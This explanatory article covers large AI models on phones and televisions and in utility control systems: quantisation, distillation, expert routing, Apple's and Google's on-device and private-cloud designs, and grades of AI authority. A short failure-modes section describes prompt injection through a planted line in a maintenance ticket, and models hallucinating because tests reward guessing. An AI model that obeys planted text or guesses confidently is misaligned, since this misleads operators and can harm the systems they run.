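# Large AI models in phones, televisions, cars, and transport, communications and power networks

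## What large models are, and where they meet physical systems

A large AI model is a neural network with billions of parameters, or learned numbers. Developers train it on broad data, and people can use it for many tasks, from answering questions to describing photographs or moving a robot arm. For most of their history, these models ran in data centres, and phones and cars reached them over the internet. Manufacturers now put smaller versions inside phones, televisions and cars, while transport authorities, telephone companies and grid operators try out larger ones in their offices and control rooms. A phone's small memory and battery limit the models it can run. Grid operators can afford the computers they need, but an error in their systems can cut off a hospital's electricity.

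### How a large model produces an answer

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, or weight, and the weights make up most of the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so the model learns patterns from examples without anyone writing the rules by hand. Most current large models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism works out which parts of the input matter most to one another.

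Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for users of its Gemini models, puts the average token at four characters, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The tokens available to a model form its vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team.

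The answer comes out one token at a time. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) gives the procedure as a formula, here slightly simplified:

*r*ₛ = LLM(*v*₁ … *v*ₘ, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ, *r*₁ … *r*ₛ₋₁)

The *v* are tokens from an image, the *t* are the tokens of the question and the *r* are the tokens of the answer. To produce answer token *s*, the model takes in the image, the question and the answer so far, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the answer and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. A model that outputs "The breaker is open" has gone through this loop a handful of times, but the loop doesn't include a check of the breaker, which would require someone to connect the model to a sensor.

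The model takes in a question much faster than it produces the answer, because it can process all the input tokens together, a stage engineers call prefill, but has to generate the answer one token at a time. Google's *Gemma 4* page for developers reports that E2B, the smallest model in the family, takes in 3,808 tokens a second on the graphics processor of an S26 Ultra phone and produces 52. Memory bandwidth limits the output speed, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each new token. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* puts that bandwidth at 50 to 90 gigabytes a second in phones and 2,000 to 3,000 in data-centre processors.

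### Images, sound and movement as tokens

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data by turning all of it into tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, the family before Gemma 4, does this with a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels. A vision encoder, a separate network of about 417 million parameters, cuts the photograph into 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. It converts each patch into a list of numbers, then averages the lists of neighbouring patches, which leaves a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 tokens. Although these tokens have no entry in the vocabulary, each is a list of the same length as those that represent words inside the model, so the transformer can process both together.

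Video is a series of such images. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a related Google model in which the vision encoder processes each frame separately. Each frame has its own allowance of tokens, and the soundtrack can be inserted between frames. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, ten seconds of video come to 2,560 tokens. Google gives a similar figure for Gemini, 263 tokens a second, or 15,780 a minute. Ten seconds of video therefore use about as many tokens as 1,500 to 2,000 words of text.

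At the speeds Google published for Gemma 4 E2B, the phone's graphics processor needs about 0.7 seconds to take in those 2,560 tokens, and its main processor needs 4.6. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer used by hobbyists and some equipment makers, takes in 133 tokens a second and needs 19 seconds, so it falls further behind for as long as the camera runs. A task with fast movement might need ten frames a second, and then even the phone's graphics processor would spend almost seven of every ten seconds just taking in the frames. These times are the token count divided by the published speeds. They are probably too low, because the vision encoder needs time too and the work of attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

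Measurements on real phones support this. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) timed small vision-language models on phones including a Pixel 9 and an iPhone 15 as they described an image in one sentence. How responsive the phone felt depended more on processing the image than on writing the answer, and a model that used fewer image tokens finished 1.8 to 2.5 times sooner than a rival. Asking for one sentence favours this result, because text is slow to generate and would take up more of the total time in a long answer.

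The obvious remedy is to use fewer tokens. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) cites a method that ran about 2.7 times faster after it dropped 75% of the image tokens. Gemma 4's larger on-device model, E4B, limits each video frame to 70 tokens by default. Each image token covers 48 by 48 pixels, so 70 tokens cover roughly 400 by 400 pixels. *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, by lucianommartins, proposes quadrupling the limit for still images but leaves the video limit unchanged.

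Fine detail is lost when a model uses fewer tokens for an image. When the Gemma Team cut the allowance for still images from 1,120 tokens to 280, E2B's score on questions about infographics fell from 63.9 to 44.6. Its score on MMMU Pro, a broader test of reasoning about images, fell only from 44.2 to 43.2. The smaller allowance is enough for a device that only has to notice a person in the doorway, but probably not for one that has to read small print on a label.

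Sound is cheaper. Gemma 4 cuts it into slices of 40 milliseconds, which makes 25 tokens a second.

Movements can also become tokens, which is how some models control robots. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which divides the range of each movement (forward, sideways, up, and three rotations) into 256 steps and gives each step a token. OpenVLA, an open robot model, reassigns the 256 least-used entries in a language model's vocabulary to these steps, then predicts the next movement the same way it would predict the next word. Using six tokens for each instant produces long sequences. *FAST* (2025) shortens them by treating a stretch of movement as a wave, much as JPEG treats a picture, and compressing it into fewer tokens. Vision-language-action models for cars take in camera images and words and output a path for the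 vehicle.

### Why run a model on the device, and what it costs

Edge deployment means running a model on or near the device that uses it, instead of in a distant data centre. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance, an industry group, gives four reasons for it.

Running a model on the device avoids the trip to the cloud and back, which adds hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about eight metres in 300 milliseconds. Local processing can also improve privacy, because data that stays on the device cannot leak from a company's servers. It can still leak from a stolen or hacked phone, though, and many products send some requests to the cloud anyway. Local models save the provider the cost of serving each request, but the owner needs more capable hardware and gets less battery life. They also keep working without a connection, which matters most in a tunnel or after a storm.

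Models small enough to run on a phone are less capable. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance estimates that a phone often has less than 4 gigabytes of memory free beyond what the operating system uses. The largest Gemma 4 model takes up 19.2 gigabytes even when compressed by storing each weight less precisely. The Gemma Team's scores for its own models show how much worse the smaller ones perform. The phone versions, E2B and E4B, have an effective 2.3 and 4.5 billion parameters.

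| Test (score out of 100) | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following simple instructions (IFEval) | 94.6 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Telecoms customer support with tools (Tau2) | 19.7 | 18.4 | 54.4 | 69.3 |
| Hard tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

The phone models follow a plain instruction almost as well as the large one. They do far worse as agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, because those tasks take many steps and several tools. The scores also overstate how useful the models are on a phone, because they were measured in "thinking mode", where a model produces a chain of reasoning before its answer. At 52 tokens a second, a chain of 1,000 tokens keeps the user waiting for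 19 seconds. Small models are improving, though, and E2B roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter model of the previous Gemma generation.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Phones and televisions mostly handle information. Substations, pumps and railway signals run on operational technology (OT), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. NIST's examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems.

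Engineers usually draw an industrial site as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. If the pressure in a water main drops, a sensor at level 0 registers the change. A controller at level 1, often a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller, follows its fixed program and speeds up the pump. The pressure appears on an operator's screen at level 2, and a site-wide database records it at level 3. Someone in an office, at levels 4 and 5, uses the record to plan next year's maintenance.

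In joint guidance with seven other government agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre) matched these levels with established and potential uses of AI:

| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
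| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, historical databases | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work and analysis of OT data |

Language models typically run at the top of the stack, using data that the operator may have exported from lower layers. Many sites separate the business network from the layers below it with a buffer zone, where firewalls control all traffic. According to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, some sites once had no connection between the two, an arrangement called an "air gap", but connected them as demand grew for data from the plant floor. SANS also cautions that the Purdue model reflects the technology of the 1990s. A sensor that reports directly to a cloud service skips most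 of the stack.

### Large models and older machine learning

Most of the AI at levels 0 to 3 does not use large models. Utilities and network operators have used statistical models and machine learning for many years, and announcements often fail to distinguish these from large models. CISA and ASD's ACSC also use the term "AI" broadly, applying it to regression formulas and even to ladder logic, the simple if-this-then-that programs inside industrial controllers.

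A model that forecasts electricity demand takes in temperatures, the day of the week and recent consumption, and outputs a number of megawatts. If it fails, that number is wrong, and its owner can measure its average error by running it against years of records. A language model in the same control room can summarise outage reports, answer questions about procedures and draft a switching order. This breadth makes it much harder to test, because nobody can list everything that people will ask it. Developers also usually build some randomness into how the software picks tokens, so the same question can get two different answers. A good record with the forecasting model is little evidence of how the language model will behave.

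When a company announces "AI for the grid", the system's inputs and outputs suggest which kind of AI it is. If it turns fixed measurements into one forecast or alarm, it is probably the older kind. If it takes in free text or mixed documents and writes new text, code or commands, it is probably a large model.

### Three grades of authority

The Purdue level shows where a piece of software sits, but not what it is allowed to do. A model on the office network with permission to send commands can do more damage than one beside the pump that only reads the pump's data. The cases that follow therefore use three grades of authority to describe what the software may do.

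In *advisory use*, the model suggests and a person decides and acts. It might report that a pump bearing is wearing out and recommend the spare pump, and the operator then switches pumps at the usual controls. In *approved action*, the model prepares the switching command, which goes out only after the operator approves it. In *closed-loop control*, the system measures, decides and switches pumps without a person approving each step. Closed-loop control, which even a thermostat uses, is old and usually works without incident, but the idea of putting a large model inside the loop is new.

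In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish more coarsely between passive AI, which recommends, and active AI, which influences control directly, and warn that with active AI a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Approved action falls between the two, and its value depends on how carefully the operator reviews each command. People tend to trust automated output without enough scrutiny (automation bias), and an operator who has approved the last two hundred commands may not read the next one closely. A system that sends a command after a countdown unless someone objects is in closed-loop control, even if it looks like it requires approval.

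### How such systems fail

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false output. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace the problem to facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to fix this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. A valve number that appears on only one drawing seems to be the same kind of fact.

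*Prompt injection* means planting text or other data in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because instructions and documents reach the model in the same stream of tokens. An attacker could hide a sentence in a maintenance ticket instructing an agent to close the ticket or do something more harmful.

*Drift* is a model's loss of accuracy over time as incoming data becomes less like its training data. A model trained to forecast a town's electricity demand before the town added rooftop solar panels will become less accurate afterwards, even though the model itself has not changed.

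A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event or defect makes many units fail at the same time. Engineers protect a critical function with a fallback, which is a simpler system or a manual procedure that takes over when the main system fails. If each fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if the fallback is a second copy of the same model, an input that makes one copy fail will very likely make the other fail too, and the chance of both failing rises towards one in a thousand.

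## Phones: running a large model on the device

In June 2026 Apple announced a family of five AI models, which it describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Three run on servers and two run on the device. The smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core (AFM stands for Apple Foundation Models), is *dense*, meaning that it uses all of its 3 billion parameters for every token. The larger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request.

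At the usual precision, 20 billion parameters take up 40 GB, but the iPhone with the most memory has only 12 GB, which all its software shares. Apple works within this limit by storing each parameter in very few bits and keeping most of the parameters in flash, the phone's permanent storage. It also used larger models to help train its own, to make them more capable for their size.

### Fewer bits for each weight

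Developers usually train a model with 16 bits for each weight, so 3 billion weights take up 6 GB. *Quantisation* rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, and the phone stores a short code for that value. A 2-bit code can represent four values. If the weights in some part of the model lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the allowed values could be −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A weight of 0.17 would then be rounded to 0.1. At 2 bits each, the 3 billion weights fit into 0.75 GB.

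Real files are slightly larger because they also store the range of each group of weights, which the software uses to turn the codes back into numbers. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran an open model on an iPhone. Each group of 64 weights in that model shares two 16-bit numbers for this purpose, so each nominally 4-bit weight takes 4.5 bits.

Rounding this coarsely would badly damage a finished model. Quantisation-aware training limits the damage by rounding during training too. The model computes each answer with rounded weights, while the training software keeps precise copies and adjusts those. Training then treats errors caused by rounding like any others and shifts other weights to compensate. Apple says it used this method on its new models but doesn't give the number of bits per weight. Its previous on-device model used 2, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language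 Models* (2025). In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) found Core Advanced's 20 billion parameters in a 4.95 GB file on a Mac, which also works out at about 2 bits each.

### Learning from a larger model

Ordinary training shows a model some text and penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In *distillation*, a larger model (the teacher) reads the same text, and the smaller model (the student) learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

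*L* = − Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the student's. *L* is smallest when the two agree on every token. In ordinary training on the sentence "The kettle is boiling", the student learns only that "boiling" came after "is". If the teacher gives 50% to "boiling", 30% to "on" and 10% to "empty", the student also learns which other words would have made sense, so it learns more from each sentence. Developers can also have the teacher generate answers and train the student on them.

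*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, called the new models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Apple hasn't said which Gemini models served as teachers. Simon found that Core Advanced uses the same 262,144-token vocabulary as Google's Gemma 3. A shared vocabulary makes it easy to compare two models' probabilities token by token, but it doesn't prove that Apple did so.

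Even a well-trained student model can store only a limited number of facts. Simon quotes Apple's warning, in its 2025 report, that that year's on-device model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

### The limit set by memory bandwidth

To produce a token, the chip has to read every weight the model uses from working memory. Suppose that memory delivers 60 GB a second, an illustrative figure. The chip can then read the 0.75 GB of a dense 3-billion-parameter model 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 times a second, which caps the output at about 80 tokens a second. The same sum for other sizes gives:

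| Parameters used for each token | Size at 2 bits | Most tokens a second at 60 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.25 GB | 240 |
| 3 billion | 0.75 GB | 80 |
| 4 billion | 1 GB | 60 |
| 20 billion | 5 GB | 12 |

Twelve tokens a second is still faster than most people read. Memory is the bigger obstacle for a dense 20-billion-parameter model, which would occupy 5 GB when a phone often has less than 4 GB free. The phone would have to close other apps to make room, or permanently reserve 5 GB for an assistant that its owner uses a few times a day.

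Actual bandwidth is somewhat higher in new iPhones. 24tv.ua's *Нові смартфони та ноутбуки Apple можуть запускати рекордно великі моделі ШІ*, a Ukrainian news item based on a report by the technology site Wccftech, gives 76 GB/s as Apple's target for running models on a phone and 115.2 GB/s for the A20 Pro, the iPhone 18 Pro's chip. These bandwidths would raise the 3-billion-parameter model's cap to about 100 and 150 tokens a second, respectively.

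Real speeds can be lower than such a cap because the chip also has to read its record of the conversation, which grows with every token, and may slow down when it gets hot. Speeds can also exceed the cap through speculative decoding, which produces several tokens from one reading of the weights. A tiny draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Simon found what appears to be such a draft model, of about 9 MiB, next to Core Advanced.

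### Twenty billion parameters in flash

A *sparse* model uses only some of its weights for each token. The usual design is the mixture of experts, which divides the part of each layer that holds most of the weights into many small blocks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model in Shams's test, has 40 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight per layer. It therefore uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token.

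The next token may need different experts, though, so developers normally keep all of them in working memory. Shams kept them in flash instead and wrote software that fetches each expert when the router picks it. Each token needs 320 experts (40 × 8), which means reading 540 MiB if none is already in memory. To reduce this reading, the software caches recently used experts and drops the one that has gone unused for longest.

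A 512 MiB cache saved nothing. When Shams replayed the expert choices from five recorded answers, the cache never held the expert that the model needed. It had room for 303 experts, but the model always used at least 312 others before it needed the same one again, because each token passes through all 40 layers before any layer is used again. The software therefore dropped each expert shortly before the model needed it. At 576 MiB, the cache held 341 experts and supplied 39% of requests. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the model produced about two to three tokens a second.

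Apple's design chooses experts much less often. A small dense network reads the prompt and selects a set of experts, then selects again as the answer grows, about every 32 tokens according to Simon's measurements. Many of the active weights belong to "shared experts", which stay in memory whatever the prompt, so each new selection replaces only some of the active weights. Apple calls the underlying technique Instruction-Following Pruning, because it cuts the large model down to a small dense one that suits the instruction. Apple fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of task.

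For a rough calculation, assume that flash delivers 2 GB a second, again an illustrative figure, and that the model uses 4 billion parameters at a time, or 1 GB. If the phone reloaded all of them for every token, each token would take at least half a second. Reloading them every 32 tokens spreads that half second over 32 tokens. Each token also needs a sixtieth of a second for reading working memory, so the phone can produce about 31 tokens a second, and the shared experts raise the figure further. However, the experts will probably be less well chosen. If an answer about a recipe turns to converting ounces into grams, the model may have to continue for some time with the experts it picked for cooking.

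### What independent tests found

Julien Simon, who writes the newsletter *The AI Realist*, tested Core Advanced alongside open models on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. Apple's licence forbids taking the software apart, so he recorded from outside which parts of the file the system read, how much memory it used and how much power it drew.

Two seconds after a long request, Core Advanced and its safety filters held 2.0 GiB of memory, including 0.7 GiB for the filters. A comparable open model of conventional design took up about 15 GiB. Core Advanced also used about a third as much energy as the best of the open models to work through 20 maths problems, but it came last of the four models in maths. This is unsurprising, since Apple advises developers in its guide not to use the model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. Twenty problems are also too few to rank the models precisely.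 The memory saving is more convincing because it follows from the design. However, an iPhone has a quarter of that Mac's memory and no fan, so it may run the model less well.

Shams's measurements come from an actual phone, though with a different model and experimental software. The weights needed for text alone total 19.5 GB, but the app's peak memory use was between 1.9 and 2.7 GiB. Writing 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, took about five minutes.

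Shams also planned 14 requests in a row to measure memory use, but stopped after the twelfth because the phone's own temperature rating had gone from "nominal" to "fair". The phone hadn't crashed, and it may not have slowed down. In a separate recording, a 512-token answer used about 1.9% of the battery in under four and a half minutes. At that rate, a full battery would last less than four hours and produce about 26,000 tokens. The estimate is uncalibrated and covers the whole phone, including a screen whose brightness varied during the test. Shams didn't score the quality of the answers.

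Testing a model on a workstation doesn't fully show how it will behave on a phone. Shams gave the same five prompts to the phone and to a Mac running a different version of the software. Both were set to always pick the most probable token, which should rule out chance. None of the five 128-token answers matched from start to finish, and one differed from the first token. When he fed the phone's own text to the Mac, so that early differences couldn't build up, the two still disagreed on 16 of 640 next tokens. Small differences in arithmetic between two programs can evidently change an answer.

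Smaller models run much faster. Saleem, a writer for Wccftech, reported a test in which one of Google's Gemma models produced 55.4 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and used 641 MB of memory with Google's software, against 2,900 MB with Apple's MLX software. In the same test, Apple's own models used half as much energy per token as software that runs on the graphics processor. The 641 MB figure is hard to interpret without the size of the Gemma model. The weights of a 2.3-billion-parameter model would take 1.15 GB at 4 bits each, so either this model was smaller or the figure excludes weights that the software reads from storage.

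The peer-reviewed study *Sometimes painful but promising* (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025) measured speed, memory and energy use on several small devices, some with graphics processors and some without. In line with the individual tests above, it concluded that quantisation eases the shortage of memory but doesn't remove the bottlenecks, especially for larger models.

Most of the evidence on answer quality comes from Apple. On text prompts, its graders preferred the new AFM 3 Core 45.6% of the time and the 2025 model 23.3%, with no preference in the remaining 31% or so. For dictation, they preferred Core Advanced to the previous system by 44.7% to 17.6%. They rated Core Advanced's voices 4.15 out of 5 and the old ones 3.87. The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* cautions that these are Apple's own evaluations of models that were still in beta. The evaluations compare Apple's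 new models only with its old ones, so they don't show whether a Gemma model of the same size would do better.

### What shipped in autumn 2026

Apple released iOS 27, which contains the new models, on 14 September 2026 (Infobae, *Apple Intelligence ya tiene fecha de lanzamiento*, 2026). It announced the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September (Apple, 2026) and began selling it on 18 September. Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, run on the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones.

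Core Advanced requires 12 GB of memory. When Apple announced it, only the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max had that much, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). The ordinary iPhone 17, then less than a year old, has 8 GB and can't run it. On phones that can, the AI features need up to 14 GB of storage, up from 8 GB (Christoffel, *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, 2026). The increase is enough to hold the 4.95 GB file that Simon found. Apple gives the same 14 GB figure for the iPhone 18 Pro and the folding iPhone Duo, so they presumably run Core Advanced too.

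Owners of these phones get little that other iPhone owners lack. In June, MacRumors' *Two iOS 27 Features Are Only Available on iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) listed controls for Siri's expressiveness and speaking speed, and more accurate dictation. In Apple's published tests of its voices and dictation, Core Advanced ran at its smallest setting, with 1 billion active parameters. The phone's 20-billion-parameter model is therefore used mainly for speech and dictation so far, although apps can also use Apple's on-device models for jobs such as summarising text. Simon found that app developers can't tune Core Advanced or keep a particular version of it, so an app may behave differently after Apple updates the model.

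Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, can answer open-ended questions, search the owner's emails and photos, and carry out actions in apps. It is still in beta. Apple began offering it in English in September and added five languages in October, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Henderson's *While iOS 27 will run on older iPhones* (2026) reported in June that Apple was withholding it from the European Union. Apple Intelligence as a whole doesn't yet work on devices bought in mainland China. Apple lists Siri AI among the features that rely on server models, so much of what makes it impressive happens outside the phone. These server models come with daily limits, and Apple plans to sell extra use.

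### When a request leaves the phone

Apple's servers use a system called Private Cloud Compute. Ordinarily, a company that receives a request can store or read it, and a thief could steal it, whatever the company's privacy policy promises. Private Cloud Compute is meant to make this technically impossible, or at least detectable.

The phone first asks the server for cryptographic proof of the software it is running, a step known as attestation. If Apple has approved that software, the phone encrypts the request so that only a server with the right key can open it. The server decrypts the request inside a protected area of its memory, runs the model, encrypts the answer and sends it back. It should then delete the request.

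Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* names five requirements for the system. "Stateless computation" means the server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. "Enforceable guarantees" means the technology itself must enforce the rules, so that users don't have to rely on a policy. "No privileged runtime access" means nobody, including Apple's engineers, may have a way to look at data on a running server, even during a breakdown. "Non-targetability" means an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole. "Verifiable transparency" means outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

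Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the largest of the new models, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require tools, and runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres. Apple therefore has to protect its users' data on another company's machines. It keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of the Google hardware in the system, and nobody can change or delete existing entries unnoticed. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers, so a compromised chip from one supplier should not be enough to deceive the phone.

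When Apple announced the system, the servers at Google didn't yet have all the protections and were to get the rest gradually over a summer preview period. InfoQ (2026) noted in July that Apple and Google hadn't disclosed which of Google's regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had booked. Apple says it will publish all the software for inspection and give researchers access to live servers. Until outsiders report their findings, the claims about the Google servers depend mostly on Apple's word. Even if the system works perfectly, it protects only privacy, and a phone can't use it without a connection.

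### Google's models for phones

Google's counterpart on Android phones is Gemini Nano, which it builds into the operating system so that many apps can share one copy. The first version, which Google's Gemini Team described in 2023, came in two sizes, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. Google distilled both from larger Gemini models and stored them at 4 bits per weight. Apple made its 3-billion-parameter model in much the same way.

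Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, the small models that anyone can download, also keep part of their weights out of fast memory. The "E" stands for "effective", because their parameter counts of 2.3 and 4.5 billion exclude large lookup tables. The model needs only a few rows of these tables for each token, so they can stay in slower storage. Apple's design goes further by handling the weights used for most of the computation in a similar way.

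The bandwidth calculation also fits Google's published speed for E2B. At 4 bits a weight, the model's 2.3 billion effective parameters take up 1.15 GB, so memory that delivers 60 GB a second allows 52 tokens a second, which is the speed Google reports on the S26 Ultra. The exact match is luck, since the phone's real bandwidth and the model's real number of bits per weight may both differ from these round figures, but it suggests that this simple calculation gives the right order of magnitude.

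Google handles requests that are too hard for the phone on its own protected servers, called Private AI Compute. Google says an external auditor has checked the design and that outsiders will later be able to verify the running system. Apple has promised researchers more access than Google has.

### How fast capability reaches phones

Small models keep getting better, and two studies have tried to measure how fast. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2025), Xiao, Cai and colleagues define a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to match its test scores. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. They found that the density of the best open models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that pace, a model would need about one-eleventh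 as many parameters to get the same score a year later, so a score that takes 30 billion parameters today would take about 3 billion.

The Gemma models provide a rough check. E2B performs about as well as the 27-billion-parameter model Google released about a year earlier, with almost twelve times fewer effective parameters. Including its lookup tables, E2B has about 5 billion parameters, which lowers the ratio to about five. E2B also relied on thinking mode, which uses extra time and battery power on a phone.

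The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) that the best open models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card match the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. One such card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of dedicated memory and about 16 times the memory bandwidth of the iPhone 18 Pro, so phones must lag further behind.

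Both studies rely on benchmarks, and developers have a strong incentive to tune small models for well-known tests. Progress is also uneven, as Gemma 4's weak scores on tool use showed. A model running on a phone may answer short questions as well as last year's best model but still fail at a task with twenty steps.

The hardware improves much more slowly. The iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB of memory, the same as its predecessor, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Duo Were Once Planned With 16GB RAM* (2026), which also reports a leaker's claim that Apple first planned 16 GB. iLounge's *iPhone Duo and iPhone 18 Pro Models Were Supposed to Have 16GB* suggests that rising memory prices may have changed the plan. Both the plan and the explanation are rumours. Even 16 GB would have been only a third more, and if the densing law held, better training would deliver an equal gain in about six weeks.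 Expensive memory probably matters more for cheaper phones, which may stay below the 12 GB that Core Advanced needs.

Apple claims the iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more memory bandwidth and up to 40% more sustained performance, thanks partly to a cooling chamber three times as large, according to Expert Reviews' *The iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max are here*.

Battery life limits how long a phone can run a model more than whether it can run one. On Simon's Mac, the processor drew 3.8 watts while Core Advanced was writing. If a phone drew the same and wrote 30 tokens a second, a 100-token answer would use about 0.02% of a 15 watt-hour battery, too little for the owner to notice. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, each one would use about 0.26%, so a hundred would use about a quarter of the battery. An assistant that ran continuously, for instance to monitor the camera, would empty the battery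 in about four hours.

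## Televisions: assistants on a shared screen

A television plugs into the wall, so battery life doesn't limit its use of AI as it does a phone's. But the assistants that Samsung, LG and Google put on televisions in 2025 and 2026 seem to rely mostly on models in the cloud. Google's *Do more with Gemini for TV* requires only 2 GB of memory, a sixth of what the newest iPhones have. The operating system and a video app need much of that. Samsung's assistant doesn't work without a network connection.

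### The three assistants

Samsung calls its assistant Vision AI Companion. The viewer presses a button on the remote and asks a question, and the answer appears on the screen with pictures and videos. Digital Today's *Samsung to reshape TV viewing with Vision AI Companion platform* gives an example in which someone asks about a film's location, and the software analyses the scene and shows information about the place.

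The assistant combines a new version of Bixby, Samsung's older voice assistant, with language models from other companies. At the worldwide launch in November, Samsung (2025) named Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity as partners. The following July, Samsung (2026) named Perplexity and Google's Gemini. Samsung does not explain in either announcement how the software chooses among them.

Some features run on the set itself. Samsung's *Answering your passions* attributes Live Translate, which produces subtitles in the viewer's language, to "on-device AI". A footnote on Samsung's US product page says the feature works only on broadcast closed captions received through an antenna, so it translates existing text and doesn't work with films on streaming services. The set's processor also sharpens low-resolution pictures and can lower the crowd noise at a football match without lowering the commentary.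 These are the kind of fixed tasks that older, smaller neural networks do well.

LG divides the work in a similar way. In January, LG (2026) announced that Gemini and Copilot would answer viewers' questions on its new sets, and that Voice ID would recognise who was speaking and switch to that person's profile. The AI section of its new chip is 5.6 times as powerful as that of a 2025 model, but LG mainly describes what the chip does for picture and sound. In August, LG (2026) presented AI Concierge, which suggests programmes based on viewing history, and a chatbot for problems with the set.

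Google's assistant, Gemini for TV, runs on televisions from several manufacturers. *Gemini comes to Google TV* (GovilPai, 2025) describes how it finds a film to suit two people's tastes, recaps the last season of a series or answers a homework question. Google later added a search of the owner's photos and tools that generate images and video, according to *Google to start rolling out these Gemini features for Google TV* (Shrivastava, 2026). Google counts over 300 million active devices on its television platforms, but far fewer can use Gemini, which requires Android 14 or later and is available in 12 countries.

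These assistants have little authority over anything that matters. LG's chatbot is advisory. If a viewer complains that the screen is too dark, it finds the right setting and explains how to change it. Gemini can change the setting itself. Schenck (2026) reports in *Gemini's new natural language TV voice control finally starts rolling out* that this feature reached some TCL televisions in June, with other makes to follow after 60 days. If Gemini gets the setting wrong, the viewer has to correct it with the remote. The data that a television collects is a more serious matter.

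### How a television recognises what is on the screen

Automatic content recognition (ACR) identifies what a television is showing. It is older than these assistants and doesn't need a large model. Manufacturers use it to recommend programmes and to sell advertising.

The television first takes a sample of the picture or sound. The Texas attorney general says some sets capture the screen every 500 milliseconds, or 7,200 times an hour.

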